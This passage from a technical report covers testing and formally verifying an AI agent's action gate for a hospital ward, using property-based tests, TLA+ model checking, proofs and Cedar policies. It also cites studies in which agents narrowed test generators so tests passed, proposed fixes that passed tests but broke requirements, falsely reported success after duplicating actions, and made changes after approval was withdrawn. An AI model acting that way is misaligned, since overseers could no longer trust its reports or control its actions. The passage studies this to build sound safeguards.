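A stateful test can also find the ward's first planted bug if it sends its commands, including `repeat_order`, through the harness and compares the model with the fake pharmacy's record.

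### How well property-based tests find bugs

For *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (2025), Ravi and Coblenz collected 426 programs that use Hypothesis. They ran mutation testing on 40 of them, making small deliberate changes to each program and counting how many the tests detected. On average, each property-based test detected about 50 times as many changes as a unit test.

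That figure compares single tests, and one property-based test runs many inputs while a unit test usually runs one. So the figure doesn't show that a suite of property-based tests is 50 times better than a suite of unit tests that took the same effort to write. The changes were also artificial. Shukla and colleagues report that the advantage remains after controlling for how much of the code each test executes.

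Ravi and Coblenz also found that 76% of the changes the tests detected were detected within the first 20 inputs. Running more inputs adds little for bugs that many inputs expose. But even 100,000 independently drawn inputs would probably miss the truncated dose, so a better generator would help far more there than a longer run. They also found that tests which look for exceptions, check types or check membership in a collection were over 19 times as effective as other kinds. This ranking may not apply to a gate, because its worst error is a wrong but well-formed ALLOW.

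Good comparisons between tools are harder to find. Researchers built *Etna*, a platform for evaluating property-based testing tools, because they needed a clear way to judge whether their own tools were worth pursuing (*Etna*, 2026).

Despite these results, developers use example tests more than property-based tests. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) studied practitioners. According to Shukla and colleagues, it found that they valued properties as executable documentation but considered finding good ones the main obstacle. Good properties are easier to find for a gate than for most software, because the gate's commitments already define what must never happen.

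### Properties written by language models

Language models can now write the properties, generators and oracles. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) instructed a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to read a Python module, find properties claimed in its code or documentation, write Hypothesis tests, run them, and report the failures it considered real. Across 933 modules from 100 packages, the agent wrote 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. One report showed that NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution that has only positive values, and the maintainers merged a fix.

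Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and agreed that 56% described real bugs, a false-alarm rate of 44% (95% confidence interval 30% to 58%). The rate across all the reports may be higher, because the 50 came from the 80% that a language model had ranked highest. The two reviewers agreed only weakly before they discussed their judgements. Of the 21 reports that got full marks under a later ranking, 18 were valid.

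Naziri and colleagues tested the same instructions with Claude Opus 5 and compared the results with those of Proptest-AI, a simpler method in which a model writes tests from the documentation but doesn't run them. The table also includes a study by Shukla and colleagues in which agents tested 25 applications that other agents had built.

| Study | What was judged, and by whom | Share that were real bugs |
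| --- | --- | --- |
| Maaz and colleagues | 50 bug reports, by two researchers | 56% |
| Naziri and colleagues, same instructions | 30 distinct test failures, by two researchers | 30% |
| Naziri and colleagues, Proptest-AI | 30 distinct test failures, by two researchers | 13% |
| Shukla and colleagues, tests based on requirements | 204 failing tests, by a language model | 95% |
| Shukla and colleagues, tests based on code | 193 failing tests, by a language model | 96% |

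The percentages depend mainly on when and how the researchers counted. Naziri and colleagues sampled the failures of finished tests, whereas Maaz and colleagues sampled reports that their agent had already decided to make. Newly generated applications probably contain more bugs than established packages, so a failure in one is more likely to be real. Shukla and colleagues used the same model to write the tests and as the judge, but people checked 25 of the bugs and agreed with the model on all of them.

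Human review greatly reduces false alarms. Naziri and colleagues used an agent to discard the obvious mistakes, then read and reproduced each remaining candidate bug themselves before reporting it. Of their 180 reports, maintainers confirmed 109, rejected 3, and had not yet decided on 68. Other people had also reported 44 of the confirmed bugs.

A false alarm wastes time, but a test that no longer fails can hide a bug. Naziri and colleagues describe a session in which the agent found and reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it. On the ward, an agent that got the counterexample of 0.1 and 0.2 mg might decide that real doses are always whole milligrams and restrict the generator to those, so that the test would pass every time. Someone should read the agent's reports along with its final tests, and compare the generator's range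 with the doses the hospital uses.

### When the property repeats the mistake

A common objection to property-based testing is that programmers repeat their own misunderstandings in their tests. A programmer who believes that all doses are whole milligrams could write a gate that drops fractions of a milligram and a test that generates only whole-milligram doses. The test would not reveal the bug, however many times it ran.

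The objection holds for mistakes that the code and the test share. If only one of them is wrong, the test can still fail, and someone then has to work out whether the mistake is in the code or the test. When Claessen and Hughes tested their unification program, they found no errors in the program but several in its specification. One property that had seemed obvious was false when a variable's value referred back to the variable itself.

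A language model that reads the code before it writes the test is especially likely to repeat the code's mistakes. Haeri and Ghelichi found in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) that a test author who reads faulty code tends to treat the fault as intended. Shukla and colleagues cite this paper, and they therefore had their agent write its first properties from the requirements document alone. Only then did the agent read the code, to look for inputs that might break those properties. A second agent received the code without the requirements.

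The two agents found 169 distinct candidate bugs between them. Both found 70, the agent that started from the requirements found another 56 alone, and the agent that had only the code found another 43 alone. The bugs that only the requirements agent found were more often broken rules about what users may do or what state should follow, while those that only the code agent found were more often crashes and errors caused by malformed input. The agents' prompts also differed in other ways, so the requirements may not explain the whole difference. In a more closely matched comparison, properties based only on the requirements found fewer bugs overall than those based only on the code. Since each agent found bugs the other missed, it makes sense for a team to use properties from both sources.

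Both agents found a bug in how a chat application enforced a permission rule. Under the requirements, a member who had the right to remove others could remove anyone whose rank wasn't higher than their own. The code checked this rule both when deciding whether to show the "kick" button and when carrying out the removal. For two members of equal rank, it hid the button but allowed the removal. The agent that had only the code tested whether the two checks agreed, and proposed to fix the disagreement by forbidding the removal. That would have made the test pass but violated the requirements, which allow removal at equal rank.

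Starting from the requirements helps only if they are complete and the reader understands them. Shukla and colleagues expect their method to do worse with thin or outdated documents. For the ward, the tester can check assumptions against the hospital's past orders without relying on anyone's reading of a document. If the tester adds those orders to the generator, a single order for 0.5 mg disproves the belief that doses are always whole milligrams.

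## Model checking of the decision logic

A model checker explores every sequence of events that a simplified description of the system allows, whereas a stateful property-based test tries only the sequences its generator produces. If the description is small enough for the search to finish and the checker finds no violations, this proves that the description satisfies the checked properties, but not that the code does.

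The description has four parts, which Dantas and colleagues write as

M = (S, S₀, R, L)

S is a finite set of states, each of which gives a value to every variable. S₀ contains the initial states. R is the set of transitions, where (s, t) is in R if the system can move from s to t in one step. L lists the basic statements that are true in each state, such as "a clinician has pressed stop". A state is reachable if a chain of transitions leads to it from an initial state, and an invariant holds if it is true in every reachable state.

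### A model of one order

The ward's third planted bug is in the code that sends an order once the gate has allowed it:

```
send_order(call, approval):
    reply = pharmacy.send(call)
    if reply == RECEIVED:
        approval.used = yes
```

The harness marks the approval as used only when the pharmacy acknowledges the order. Three variables are enough to model this for a single order:

- `approval` is none, granted or used
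- `sent` is the number of times the system has sent the order (0, 1 or 2)
- `stop` is true once a clinician has pressed stop

The three variables have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible combinations of values. The count of sends can stop at 2 because a second send on one approval already breaks Commitment A.

The model below is in TLA+, a language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed for describing systems by their states and transitions.

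```
Init  == approval = "none" /\ sent = 0 /\ stop = FALSE

Grant == approval = "none" /\ approval' = "granted"
         /\ UNCHANGED <<sent, stop>>

Send  == approval = "granted" /\ ~stop /\ sent < 2
         /\ sent' = sent + 1
         /\ approval' \in {"granted", "used"}
         /\ UNCHANGED stop

Stop  == ~stop /\ stop' = TRUE
         /\ UNCHANGED <<approval, sent>>

Next  == Grant \/ Send \/ Stop

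SentOnce == sent <= 1
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `~` means "not" and `\in` means "is one of". A prime marks a variable's value after the step. `Send` is possible only if the approval is granted and nobody has pressed stop. After `Send`, the approval is used if the acknowledgement arrived, and still granted if the acknowledgement was lost. `SentOnce` is the invariant.

TLC, the model checker for TLA+, can search this model. By default it also reports deadlocks, which are states with no next step. The ward's model has harmless deadlocks, such as the state after a clinician has approved an order and then pressed stop, so the tester turns off the deadlock check.

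### The language model as a free choice

The specification has no variable for the language model. `Next` lists the possible steps without specifying which one happens, and TLC tries them all. The agent can therefore propose the order at any moment, repeatedly or never. It can also propose calls that the gate denies, but the specification can omit these because they change nothing.

*Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, a post on a personal security blog, describes this approach as treating the language model as a process that may return any string at every step. The post also objects that some counterexamples may need outputs that no real model would produce, and that these can be hard to tell from genuine flaws. This is a fair concern for a long, contrived attack, but it matters less for the third planted bug, which needs only an agent that repeats a call after getting no reply.

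### Breadth-first search

TLC searches the states in order of their distance from the start:

```
seen = queue = the initial states (after checking each one)
while queue is not empty:
    s = take the oldest state from queue
    for each state t that one step can reach from s:
        if t is not in seen:
            add t to seen;  parent[t] = s
            if t breaks the invariant: return the path to t
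            add t to queue
return "the invariant holds"
```

On the ward, the search goes like this, with each state written as (approval, sent, stop):

| Steps from the start | New states |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | (none, 0, no) |
| 1 | (granted, 0, no), (none, 0, yes) |
| 2 | (granted, 1, no), (used, 1, no), (granted, 0, yes) |
| 3 | (granted, 2, no), which breaks the invariant |

Following the stored parents back from the last state gives the counterexample:

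1. A clinician grants the approval.
2. The system sends the order, and the acknowledgement gets lost.
3. The system sends the order again.

No shorter counterexample exists. The queue is first in, first out, so the search examines every state two steps from the start before any state three steps away, and it would have stopped earlier if two steps could break the invariant. The shortest counterexample contains no irrelevant events, so it is easier to understand and the tester doesn't need a separate shrinking step.

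The scripted scenario for the first planted bug misses this one because it injects no faults. Its fake pharmacy acknowledges the first order, and the gate correctly denies the second. TLC finds the bug because the model allows an acknowledgement to go missing. If the modeller had assumed that every reply arrives, TLC would have reported no error.

### Repairing the lost acknowledgement

The simplest repair is to mark the approval as used before sending the order. In the model, this changes only one line of `Send`, which now always sets `approval` to "used". TLC then finds six reachable states, none of which breaks the invariant.

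The drawback is that an order that never reached the pharmacy has still used up its approval, so a clinician has to approve it again. The harness can't detect when this has happened, because a lost request and a lost acknowledgement look the same to the sender (Li 2026, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*). If the pharmacy did receive the first order, the second approval gives the patient a second dose without violating Commitment A. The approval screen should therefore warn the clinician that an earlier order may have gone through.

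Asking the pharmacy before resending an order doesn't always prevent a duplicate. Li proves this by comparing two cases after a request has timed out. In one the request is lost, and in the other it is still in transit. Until it arrives, every query gets the same answer in both cases. A sender that is sure to complete the order in the first case must eventually resend it, so it will also resend in the second case if the original is still in transit, and the original may then arrive too. Waiting before the query works only if someone knows a request's maximum transit time.

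Li tested nine language models on simulated services such as billing and e-mail. When only the acknowledgement was lost, frontier models told to act exactly once duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had already happened before retrying. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. Across all the models and faults, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action, so an agent's own report is an unreliable way to judge whether it passed a test.

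An idempotency key solves the problem at the receiving end. The sender attaches an identifier to the request, and the service carries out a request with that identifier at most once, answering repeats with the original result. When every simulated service accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had omitted the key from its first attempt or changed it on the retry. On the ward, the harness should therefore attach the key, which could be the approval's number. A retry would then be safe without a new approval, provided the pharmacy's software supports keys.

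### A stop between the decision and the order

In the model, `Send` reads the stop switch and sends the order in a single step. Nothing can happen in between, so TLC confirms that no order leaves after a stop. The real harness takes two steps: the gate returns ALLOW, and then the harness contacts the pharmacy. A more faithful model splits them, with a new variable `decided` that starts as false:

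```
Decide == approval = "granted" /\ ~stop
          /\ approval' = "used" /\ decided' = TRUE
          /\ UNCHANGED <<sent, stop>>

Send   == decided
          /\ sent' = sent + 1 /\ decided' = FALSE
          /\ UNCHANGED <<approval, stop>>
```

`Grant` and `Stop` leave `decided` unchanged, and `Next` now includes `Decide`. Commitment B becomes the property that `sent` never changes in a step that begins when `stop` is true. TLC finds a four-step counterexample: grant, decide, stop, send.

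The ward's code is the same in both cases, but the modeller's choice of what counts as one step determines whether the checker can find the race. Each step in the model should therefore stand for an action that no other actor can interrupt in the real system.

Reading the stop switch again just before sending shortens the gap but doesn't close it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares checking for a stop once per step with checking before every tool start, and says that the second closes the race. On the ward this is true only if nothing can come between the check and the send. One way to ensure that is to make the sending code and the stop button take the same lock. Then either the order leaves first or the stop takes effect first, and the screen shows "stopped" only once the button has the lock. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines a similar but stronger guarantee, that once the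 caller has observed the stop, no further effect of the run may land. With the lock, an order that left before the stop can still reach the pharmacy after it.

Races like this are hard to catch by running the system. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports that one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs and that nobody found the cause. It recommends pressing stop in every phase of a run and repeating the phases most prone to races thirty times. It also recommends ordering events by sequence number, because two events in the same millisecond have the same timestamp.

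### Checking authority at the moment of the effect

A clinician can also withdraw an approval after the gate has read it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization for such cases. Even if an earlier check passed, the service that makes the change must check, in the same indivisible operation, that a current approval covers exactly that change.

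Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published and repaired security flaws in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the product still accepted an approval after the facts behind it had changed, for example after a script had been rewritten. Thirteen of the 17 flaws concern one product, so the collection doesn't show how common such flaws are.

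In an experiment with three simulated services, the approval or another required fact changed just after a positive check. A second check before the write let the unauthorized change through in all three services, while a check inside the write blocked it every time. Notifying the agent also helps. When an owner withdrew approval or changed a required fact during a task, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs without a notice and in 1 of 36 with one. But an owner can withdraw approval after the agent reads its last message, so a notice can't replace the check inside the write.

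On the ward, the approvals and the pharmacy belong to separate systems, so a single indivisible check is difficult. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation. The approval service issues a permit that covers one exact change, works once and expires. The receiving service uses up the permit in the same operation as the change. If a clinician withdraws the approval, the permit stays valid until it expires. A short lifetime limits this risk but causes some legitimate orders to fail. In a test across two virtual machines, about 97% of changes to separate records went through with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and practically all did with 300.

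A gate that checks conditions separately can also let an order through when no single approval meets all of them. Suppose an approval counts only for the version of the patient's record that the clinician saw. One clinician approves an order on version 7. A blood result then creates version 8, and a second clinician approves the order on that version but withdraws the approval. A check for any live approval passes because of the first clinician's approval, and a check for any approval of version 8 passes because of the second's, so the gate accepts the order even though version 8 has no live approval. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in constructed cases, but it is easy to make when two services each check one condition, and a model with two approvals and two record versions is enough to reveal it.

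### How the number of states grows

Each order has three values of `approval` and three of `sent`, so n orders with one shared stop switch have at most

2 × 9<sup>n</sup>

states. That is 18 for one order, 1,062,882 for six and about 7 billion for ten. This growth is called state explosion. The search visits only reachable states, which may be far fewer. With the simple repair for the third bug, each order has only three reachable combinations, so six orders have 2 × 3<sup>6</sup> = 1,458 reachable states. The growth is still exponential. For comparison, Khan used TLC to check the core of a gate for agent actions and explored up to 75 million states.

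Several techniques reduce the work:

- **Symmetry.** If the rules treat all orders alike, swapping two orders makes no difference, and the checker can keep one state from each group of equivalent ones. For six orders, this reduces the maximum from 1,062,882 to 6,006. It is invalid if a rule distinguishes between the orders, for instance by giving one drug priority.
- **Abstraction.** The modeller replaces detailed values with a few that matter. The ward's model has no doses at all and assumes that the gate matches orders to approvals correctly. It therefore can't reveal the second planted bug, the truncated doses.
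- **Symbolic checking.** The checker stores a formula that describes many states at once. For example, "nobody has pressed stop" covers half of the possible states, however many orders there are.
- **Bounded checking.** The checker looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length.

Bounded checking turns the search into a question for a program that solves logical formulas. With I for the initial condition, R for the transitions and P for the invariant, a violation after three steps exists if some states satisfy

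I(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ R(s₁, s₂) ∧ R(s₂, s₃) ∧ ¬P(s₃)

For the unrepaired ward, one solution is the sequence grant, send, send. With a bound of two steps, the checker would find no solution and miss the bug.

### Five model checkers on a drone

Whether a check finishes can depend on the tool. In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet compared five model checkers on the decision logic of a drone that inspects pylons. The logic has 16 variables with 221,184 combinations of values, and it chooses among 17 actions, such as landing or warning the operator. They also made a small version with 64 combinations and gave each checker 20 minutes per property.

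| Checker | Method | Small version | Full version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProB | Lists states one by one | 1.6–31.3 s | Verified nothing |
| SPIN | Lists states one by one | Verified one of three properties | Verified nothing |
| TLC | Lists states one by one | 1.1–1.4 s | Verified nothing |
| Alloy | Bounded, up to 50 steps | 0.4–0.6 s | 1.0–4.0 s |
| NuSMV | Symbolic | About 0.01 s | 0.02–0.6 s |

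Alloy's results are weaker than NuSMV's, since a counterexample of more than 50 steps could still exist.

Dinh and Holvoet attribute the failures to state explosion, but the number of transitions is probably a greater problem than the number of states. TLC handled 75 million states in Khan's work, far more than the 221,184 combinations here. The drone's surroundings can change in any way between two steps, so until the researchers add assumptions, any combination may follow any other, which allows about 49 billion transitions. On the ward, each state has only a few possible successors, so TLC is a reasonable choice. Dinh and Holvoet themselves warn against generalizing from one case.

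The method used to find assumptions for the drone can also be used for the ward. The tester first checks a property with no assumptions. If the counterexample is unrealistic, the tester adds an assumption that rules it out and checks again. For example, proving that the drone always warns its operator about a low battery requires assuming that the radio link never fails completely. The operator can use the final list of assumptions to see when the guarantee applies. Dubious assumptions, such as "the pharmacy always replies", are also easy to spot in the list.

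### Whether an approved order is ever sent

The ward's liveness property is that an approved order eventually goes out unless a clinician presses stop:

□(approval = granted → ◇(sent ≥ 1 ∨ stop))

Here ◇ means "now or at some later step". TLC finds that the ward's model violates this property. In the counterexample, a clinician grants the approval and nothing ever happens after that. In a finite model, a violation of a liveness property is always a path into an endless loop, so the checker has to look for loops as well as bad states.

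The modeller rules out such idle runs by adding a fairness assumption. Weak fairness means that a step that stays continuously possible must eventually happen. The property holds in the first model with weak fairness for `Send`. But `Send` in that model includes the agent's proposal, so this assumes that the language model will eventually propose the order, which nobody can guarantee.

In the split model, the agent's proposal belongs to `Decide`, and only the harness performs `Send`. The modeller can therefore assume fairness for `Send` alone and check a more useful property, that every order the gate has allowed eventually goes out. This property fails if the harness drops allowed orders. Once the stop repair is in place, the property also needs an exception for a stop.

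Weak fairness doesn't guarantee that the request is ever sent if the connection to the pharmacy keeps failing and recovering, because sending never stays possible. Strong fairness covers this case by assuming that a step that becomes possible again and again eventually happens. The real harness may not satisfy that assumption, since its retries could all fall during outages.

Khan leaves liveness out of the stop guarantees. That is defensible for a stop, but a hospital would want to know whether approved orders get stuck.

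### Models written by a language model

Writing formal models takes skill, and language models can now do part of the work. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 designed rules for groups of agents that share resources and exchange messages. It wrote them in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary program code and translates automatically into TLA+. Where an agent has a choice, such as whether to approve a document or ask for changes, the PlusCal code uses `either ... or`, and TLC tries both. If TLC found a violation, Claude used the counterexample to revise the rules.

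Of 48 tasks, 30 passed TLC at the first attempt and the other 18 after one to four repairs. The models had between 30 and 7.7 million states, and TLC finished each in under a minute. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. In one task, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor write a survey. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The analyst had stopped after handling one request from each researcher. When the reviewer later asked a researcher for changes, the researcher sent the analyst new data and got no reply, which left the researcher, the reviewer and the editor all waiting.

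These results depend on limits and simplifications. By default, TLC allowed at most three messages to wait in each channel. Xia and colleagues also tried limits of five and seven on five of the largest tasks. Four passed again, and one timed out, as it had with a limit of three. Five of the repairs were for timeouts, and a repair of this kind can make the rules pass by removing behaviour the task needs. The researchers checked only safety properties and left out liveness because some endless loops are legitimate, such as a reviewer who keeps rejecting a document.

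Checked rules also helped the agents in practice, but less than the clean results might suggest. In 270 runs on 15 tasks, agents got stuck in 31.1% of runs with rules that had failed TLC and in 14.1% with rules that had passed. For the rules that passed, TLC had ruled out deadlocks in the model, but the software enforced only who could use which channels and locks, and left the order of steps to the agents' prompts. The ward's operator should count a property as verified only if code enforces every step assumed in the model.

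Mirzenco (2026), *Specifying a multimodal AI orchestrator in TLA+ before implementation*, is a developer's account from the TLA+ mailing list. It describes ordinary code that coordinates AI services for text, images and video, which is closer to the ward's gate. The model lets each service return different outcomes, such as success or a timeout, and TLC explored about 58,000 states for the server and 30,000 for the user interface. TLC found a task that started a second time while the first attempt was still running, much like the ward's double order. It also found a fault that a model limited to two retries would have missed, because the fault appeared only with three. The account is self-reported and the model isn't public, so nobody else can check these findings or the claim of three months without logic failures.

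### Replaying counterexamples on the running system

A counterexample may come from a mistake in the model, so a tester can check it by carrying out its steps on the real software. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, do this for protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. They translate each protocol's documents into TLA+ and check the resulting model against 11 security principles, one per TLC run, because a combined run would stop at the first violation. An adapter then turns each step of a counterexample into a real request to the software, and a test checks whether the software violates the same principle.

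The models label every step as an action of the protocol, the environment or an attacker, so a reader can see whether a violation requires an attacker. Zheng and Zhang then sort the violations by cause. The protocol may permit the behaviour, the software may break one of the protocol's stated rules, or both may be at fault. A violation can also be a false alarm from the model, or come from a document too vague to settle the question.

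They report 33 violations across five protocols. Many concern precautions that a protocol only recommends or never mentions, so not all of them are bugs. The models are small, with two or three agents each. The researchers also ran 42 tests on real software but are withholding the full results until the maintainers have had time to respond, so it isn't yet known how often a replay confirmed a counterexample.

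The ward's tester can replay the sequence *grant, send, send* with a scripted scenario. A program presses the approve button, the scripted model proposes the order, and the fake pharmacy records it but sends no reply. The model then proposes the order again. If the fake pharmacy has two orders, the bug is real, and the scenario can stay in the test suite to check the repair. To replay *grant, decide, stop, send*, the test has to pause the harness after the gate returns ALLOW, press stop, and then let the harness continue.

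Replay can expose a false alarm but not a bug that the model leaves out. A TLA+ model of the ward without `repeat_order` would pass every check while the real tool kept sending unapproved orders. So the tester has to compare the model with the code even when TLC finds nothing wrong.

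## Proofs about the rules, and tests of production code against a proved model

A TLC search covers only the number of orders in the model, so a result for six orders does not guarantee the same result for seven. A proof can cover any number of orders and runs of any length, because it examines one arbitrary step instead of visiting every state.

### Proving that the repaired gate sends each order at most once

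With the simple repair for the double-sending bug, the harness marks an approval as used before it sends the order. Suppose each approval has its own number x. Let sent(x) be the number of times the system has sent the order, and let used(x) be 1 if the harness has marked the approval as used and 0 otherwise. The claim is

sent(x) ≤ 1

A proof by induction has to show that the claim is true at the start and that no step can make it false. The second part fails for this claim because of a state in which the system has sent the order once but the approval is still unused. The claim is true in that state, but the next step can send the order again and make it false. The repaired system never reaches that state, but the claim alone doesn't rule it out.

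The solution is to prove something stronger:

sent(x) = used(x)

- At the start, both numbers are 0.
- When a clinician grants the approval, neither number changes.
- The system can send the order only if the approval is unused, so both numbers are 0 before this step. Afterwards both are 1.
- Pressing stop changes neither number, and nor does any step that concerns another approval.

Since used(x) is never more than 1, sent(x) is never more than 1 either. A statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves is an inductive invariant. The proof works for any number of orders and doesn't need the limit of two sends that kept the TLA+ model finite. For the unrepaired harness, the proof fails at the sending step, because a lost acknowledgement leaves sent(x) at 1 and used(x) at 0.

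If the harness decides and sends in separate steps, the invariant needs another term. Let pending(x) be 1 after the gate has allowed the order and before the harness has sent it. Then

sent(x) + pending(x) = used(x)

The decision raises pending(x) and used(x) together, and sending lowers pending(x) by one and raises sent(x) by one.

Larger systems need invariants that are harder to find. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from etcd, a database that runs on several servers. The servers elect a leader for each numbered term, and the goal is to prove that no term has two leaders. The invariant adds that every leader has votes from a quorum and that each server votes for at most one candidate per term. Any two quorums share at least one server, so if a term had two leaders, some server would have voted for both, which the invariant forbids.

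### Cedar's model and its production code

The induction is about a description of the gate, so it would still hold if the production code truncated doses. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had to connect a proof to production code when it developed Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team did it.

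Two of the ward's rules could look like this in Cedar:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"order_drug", resource)
when { context.approved };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"order_drug", resource)
when { context.drug_class == "opioid" };
```

Here `principal` is whoever makes the request, `resource` is what the request concerns, and `context` holds other facts about the request. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does. Cedar would therefore deny an opioid order even if a clinician had approved it.

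The team wrote a readable model of Cedar in Lean, the proof language that Shivakumar and colleagues used for their monitor, and the production code in Rust. The model has 1,673 lines and the Rust code 15,693. Much of the difference is optimizations, helpful error messages, and parts such as the parser that the model leaves out. Another 5,714 lines of Lean prove these properties of the model:

- If any forbid policy matches, Cedar denies the request.
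- If no permit policy matches, Cedar denies the request.
- If Cedar allows a request, some permit policy matched.
- The order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference.
- Cedar can skip policies that are irrelevant to a request without changing the decision.
- A policy that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as using "less than" on two users.
- Every function terminates.

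The validator checks policies against a schema, which lists the types of data and the actions in an application. Proofs about the validator take up 4,686 lines, compared with 347 for proofs about the code that makes decisions. A team that only wants to prove how permissions and prohibitions combine therefore has much less work.

The first property doesn't cover a ban that Cedar fails to evaluate. If a policy reads a missing fact, its evaluation fails and Cedar ignores the policy. Ignoring a permit policy is safe, because Cedar denies requests by default. But if the ward's harness failed to supply `drug_class`, Cedar would ignore the ban on opioids and allow the order. The property would still be true, because a policy that fails to evaluate doesn't match. The validator prevents this only if every request conforms to the schema, so a tester should check that the harness rejects requests that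 don't.

### Differential random testing

The team checks the production code against the model with differential random testing, which runs both on the same random inputs and compares the answers. Each input consists of policies, data about users and resources, and a request. The tests run for six hours a day on each target and usually process millions of inputs. The Lean model is fast enough to serve as the oracle, taking a median of 6 microseconds per decision compared with 10 for the Rust code.

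As with the ward's approvals and orders, the generator has to create the parts of an input together. Otherwise most policies would refer to users or attributes that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error handling. Cedar's generator creates a schema, then data that fits it, then policies and requests that refer to the data. A second generator produces conditions with type errors to test error handling. But in a typical run, 35.5% of the first generator's conditions were just "true" or "false". The team added a generator of more varied expressions, which reduced that share to 9.7%.

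The random tests found 21 bugs. Some of the tests compare the Rust code with the model, while others check a property of the Rust code directly.

| Test | Bugs found |
| --- | --- |
| Rust and Lean make the same decision on a policy with conditions | 6 |
| Rust and Lean make the same decision on several policies without conditions | 0 |
| Rust and Lean validators agree | 4 |
| Printing a policy and parsing the result gives the same policy | 6 |
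| The same, with automatic formatting in between | 2 |
| Policies that pass the validator never cause type errors | 3 |
| The parser survives random bytes | 0 |

The six decision bugs concerned string lengths, function names and IP addresses, and none concerned how permissions and prohibitions combine. In one case the mistake was in the Lean model, which rejected a valid IP address format. A disagreement between the model and the production code therefore shows that there is a mistake, but not which program contains it.

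The team found four more bugs during the proof work, all in the validator. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed it because such inputs are extremely rare. Lean requires a proof that every recursive function terminates, and the team found the bug while constructing that proof.

Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the random tests missed, including this one. In three cases the generators never produced the right input, in three they produced only well-formed input, and in three the tests didn't call the affected function. One of the nine was in the operator that decides whether a user belongs to a group, where an error can change who gets access.

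To avoid having separate programs, the team considered putting the Lean code into production, but few programmers know Lean, and Lean compiles to C, which makes faults hard to trace. The team also considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but in 2024 the tools for this couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library.

The ward could use the same method on a smaller scale by turning the few lines of pseudocode that served as the model in the stateful tests into a Lean program. Comparing that program with the production gate would reveal the truncated doses, provided the generator often creates an approval and an order with slightly different doses.

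### Comparing two sets of policies with a solver

Rules change more often than the engine that evaluates them, so a team also needs to know what each change does. Let A(r) mean that the old policies allow request r, and B(r) that the new ones do, where r includes all the data that the policies read. The two sets are equivalent if no r exists for which

A(r) ≠ B(r)

A program translates both sets into logical formulas and has a solver search for such an r. If the solver proves that none exists, the two sets allow exactly the same requests. Otherwise it returns a request that one set allows and the other denies. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) designed the language in *Cedar* so that the translation is exact and the question always has a computable answer. On their example applications, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

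AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which a shop changes its rule for bulk discounts. Let q be the number of items, and let L mean that the order includes a limited-edition product:

old: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L

new: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

The extra condition narrows an exception, so every order that got the discount before still gets it, and limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items now get it too. The tool labels the new rule "More permissive".

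On the ward, a team could run this comparison on every change and require a person to review any change that allows more. The property-based tests checked only sampled cases of the claim that adding a prohibition never allows more, whereas a solver can prove or disprove it for a given pair of policy sets. However, the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both versions share, such as a missing ban on opioids.

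### Cedar as a gate for tool calls

AWS sells a gate for agents that uses Cedar. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), it became generally available in thirteen regions in March 2026. A gateway between the agent and its tools evaluates every request that passes through it and denies any that no policy permits. It also hides tools from the model if the policies would always deny them.

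In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, one policy lets the user John process refunds of less than $500. The policy can rely on John's name because it comes from his login token, which the model can't change. But the model supplies the refund amount in its own call, so the policy has to limit it.

Administrators can write their rules in English and have a language model translate them. The service then checks that the tools and arguments used in the translated rules exist. This check would have caught the AgentDojo rule that used `recipient` when the argument was called `recipients`. A solver also looks for policies that allow everything or can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". AWS claims that these checks significantly improve the translations but publishes no figures.

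AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an emergency stop, an unconditional forbid policy that overrides every permission. For the ward's Commitment B (no order after a clinician presses stop), the tester would still have to check what happens to an order that the gateway has allowed but the pharmacy hasn't yet received. The tester should also check the gateway's mode, because in AWS's LOG_ONLY mode the gateway records its decisions but blocks nothing, and an oracle that read only the decision log would still pass the system.

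Cedar policies can't store anything between requests, so they can't record that an order has used up its approval. The ward's harness would have to keep that record and supply `approved` as a fact. Cedar's proofs don't cover this record-keeping, which is where the double-sending bug was.

### LeanGuard

The proofs in *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) cover the history of the run. Its rules are written in Lean and can use *previously*, *once* and *since*, the operators in the ward's formulas. LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permission holds, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable prohibition holds, and no check ends in an error. It therefore denies a call when data is missing, even where Cedar would skip the prohibition. Like the repaired ward, LeanGuard records an operation before running the tool and keeps the record if the outcome is unknown.

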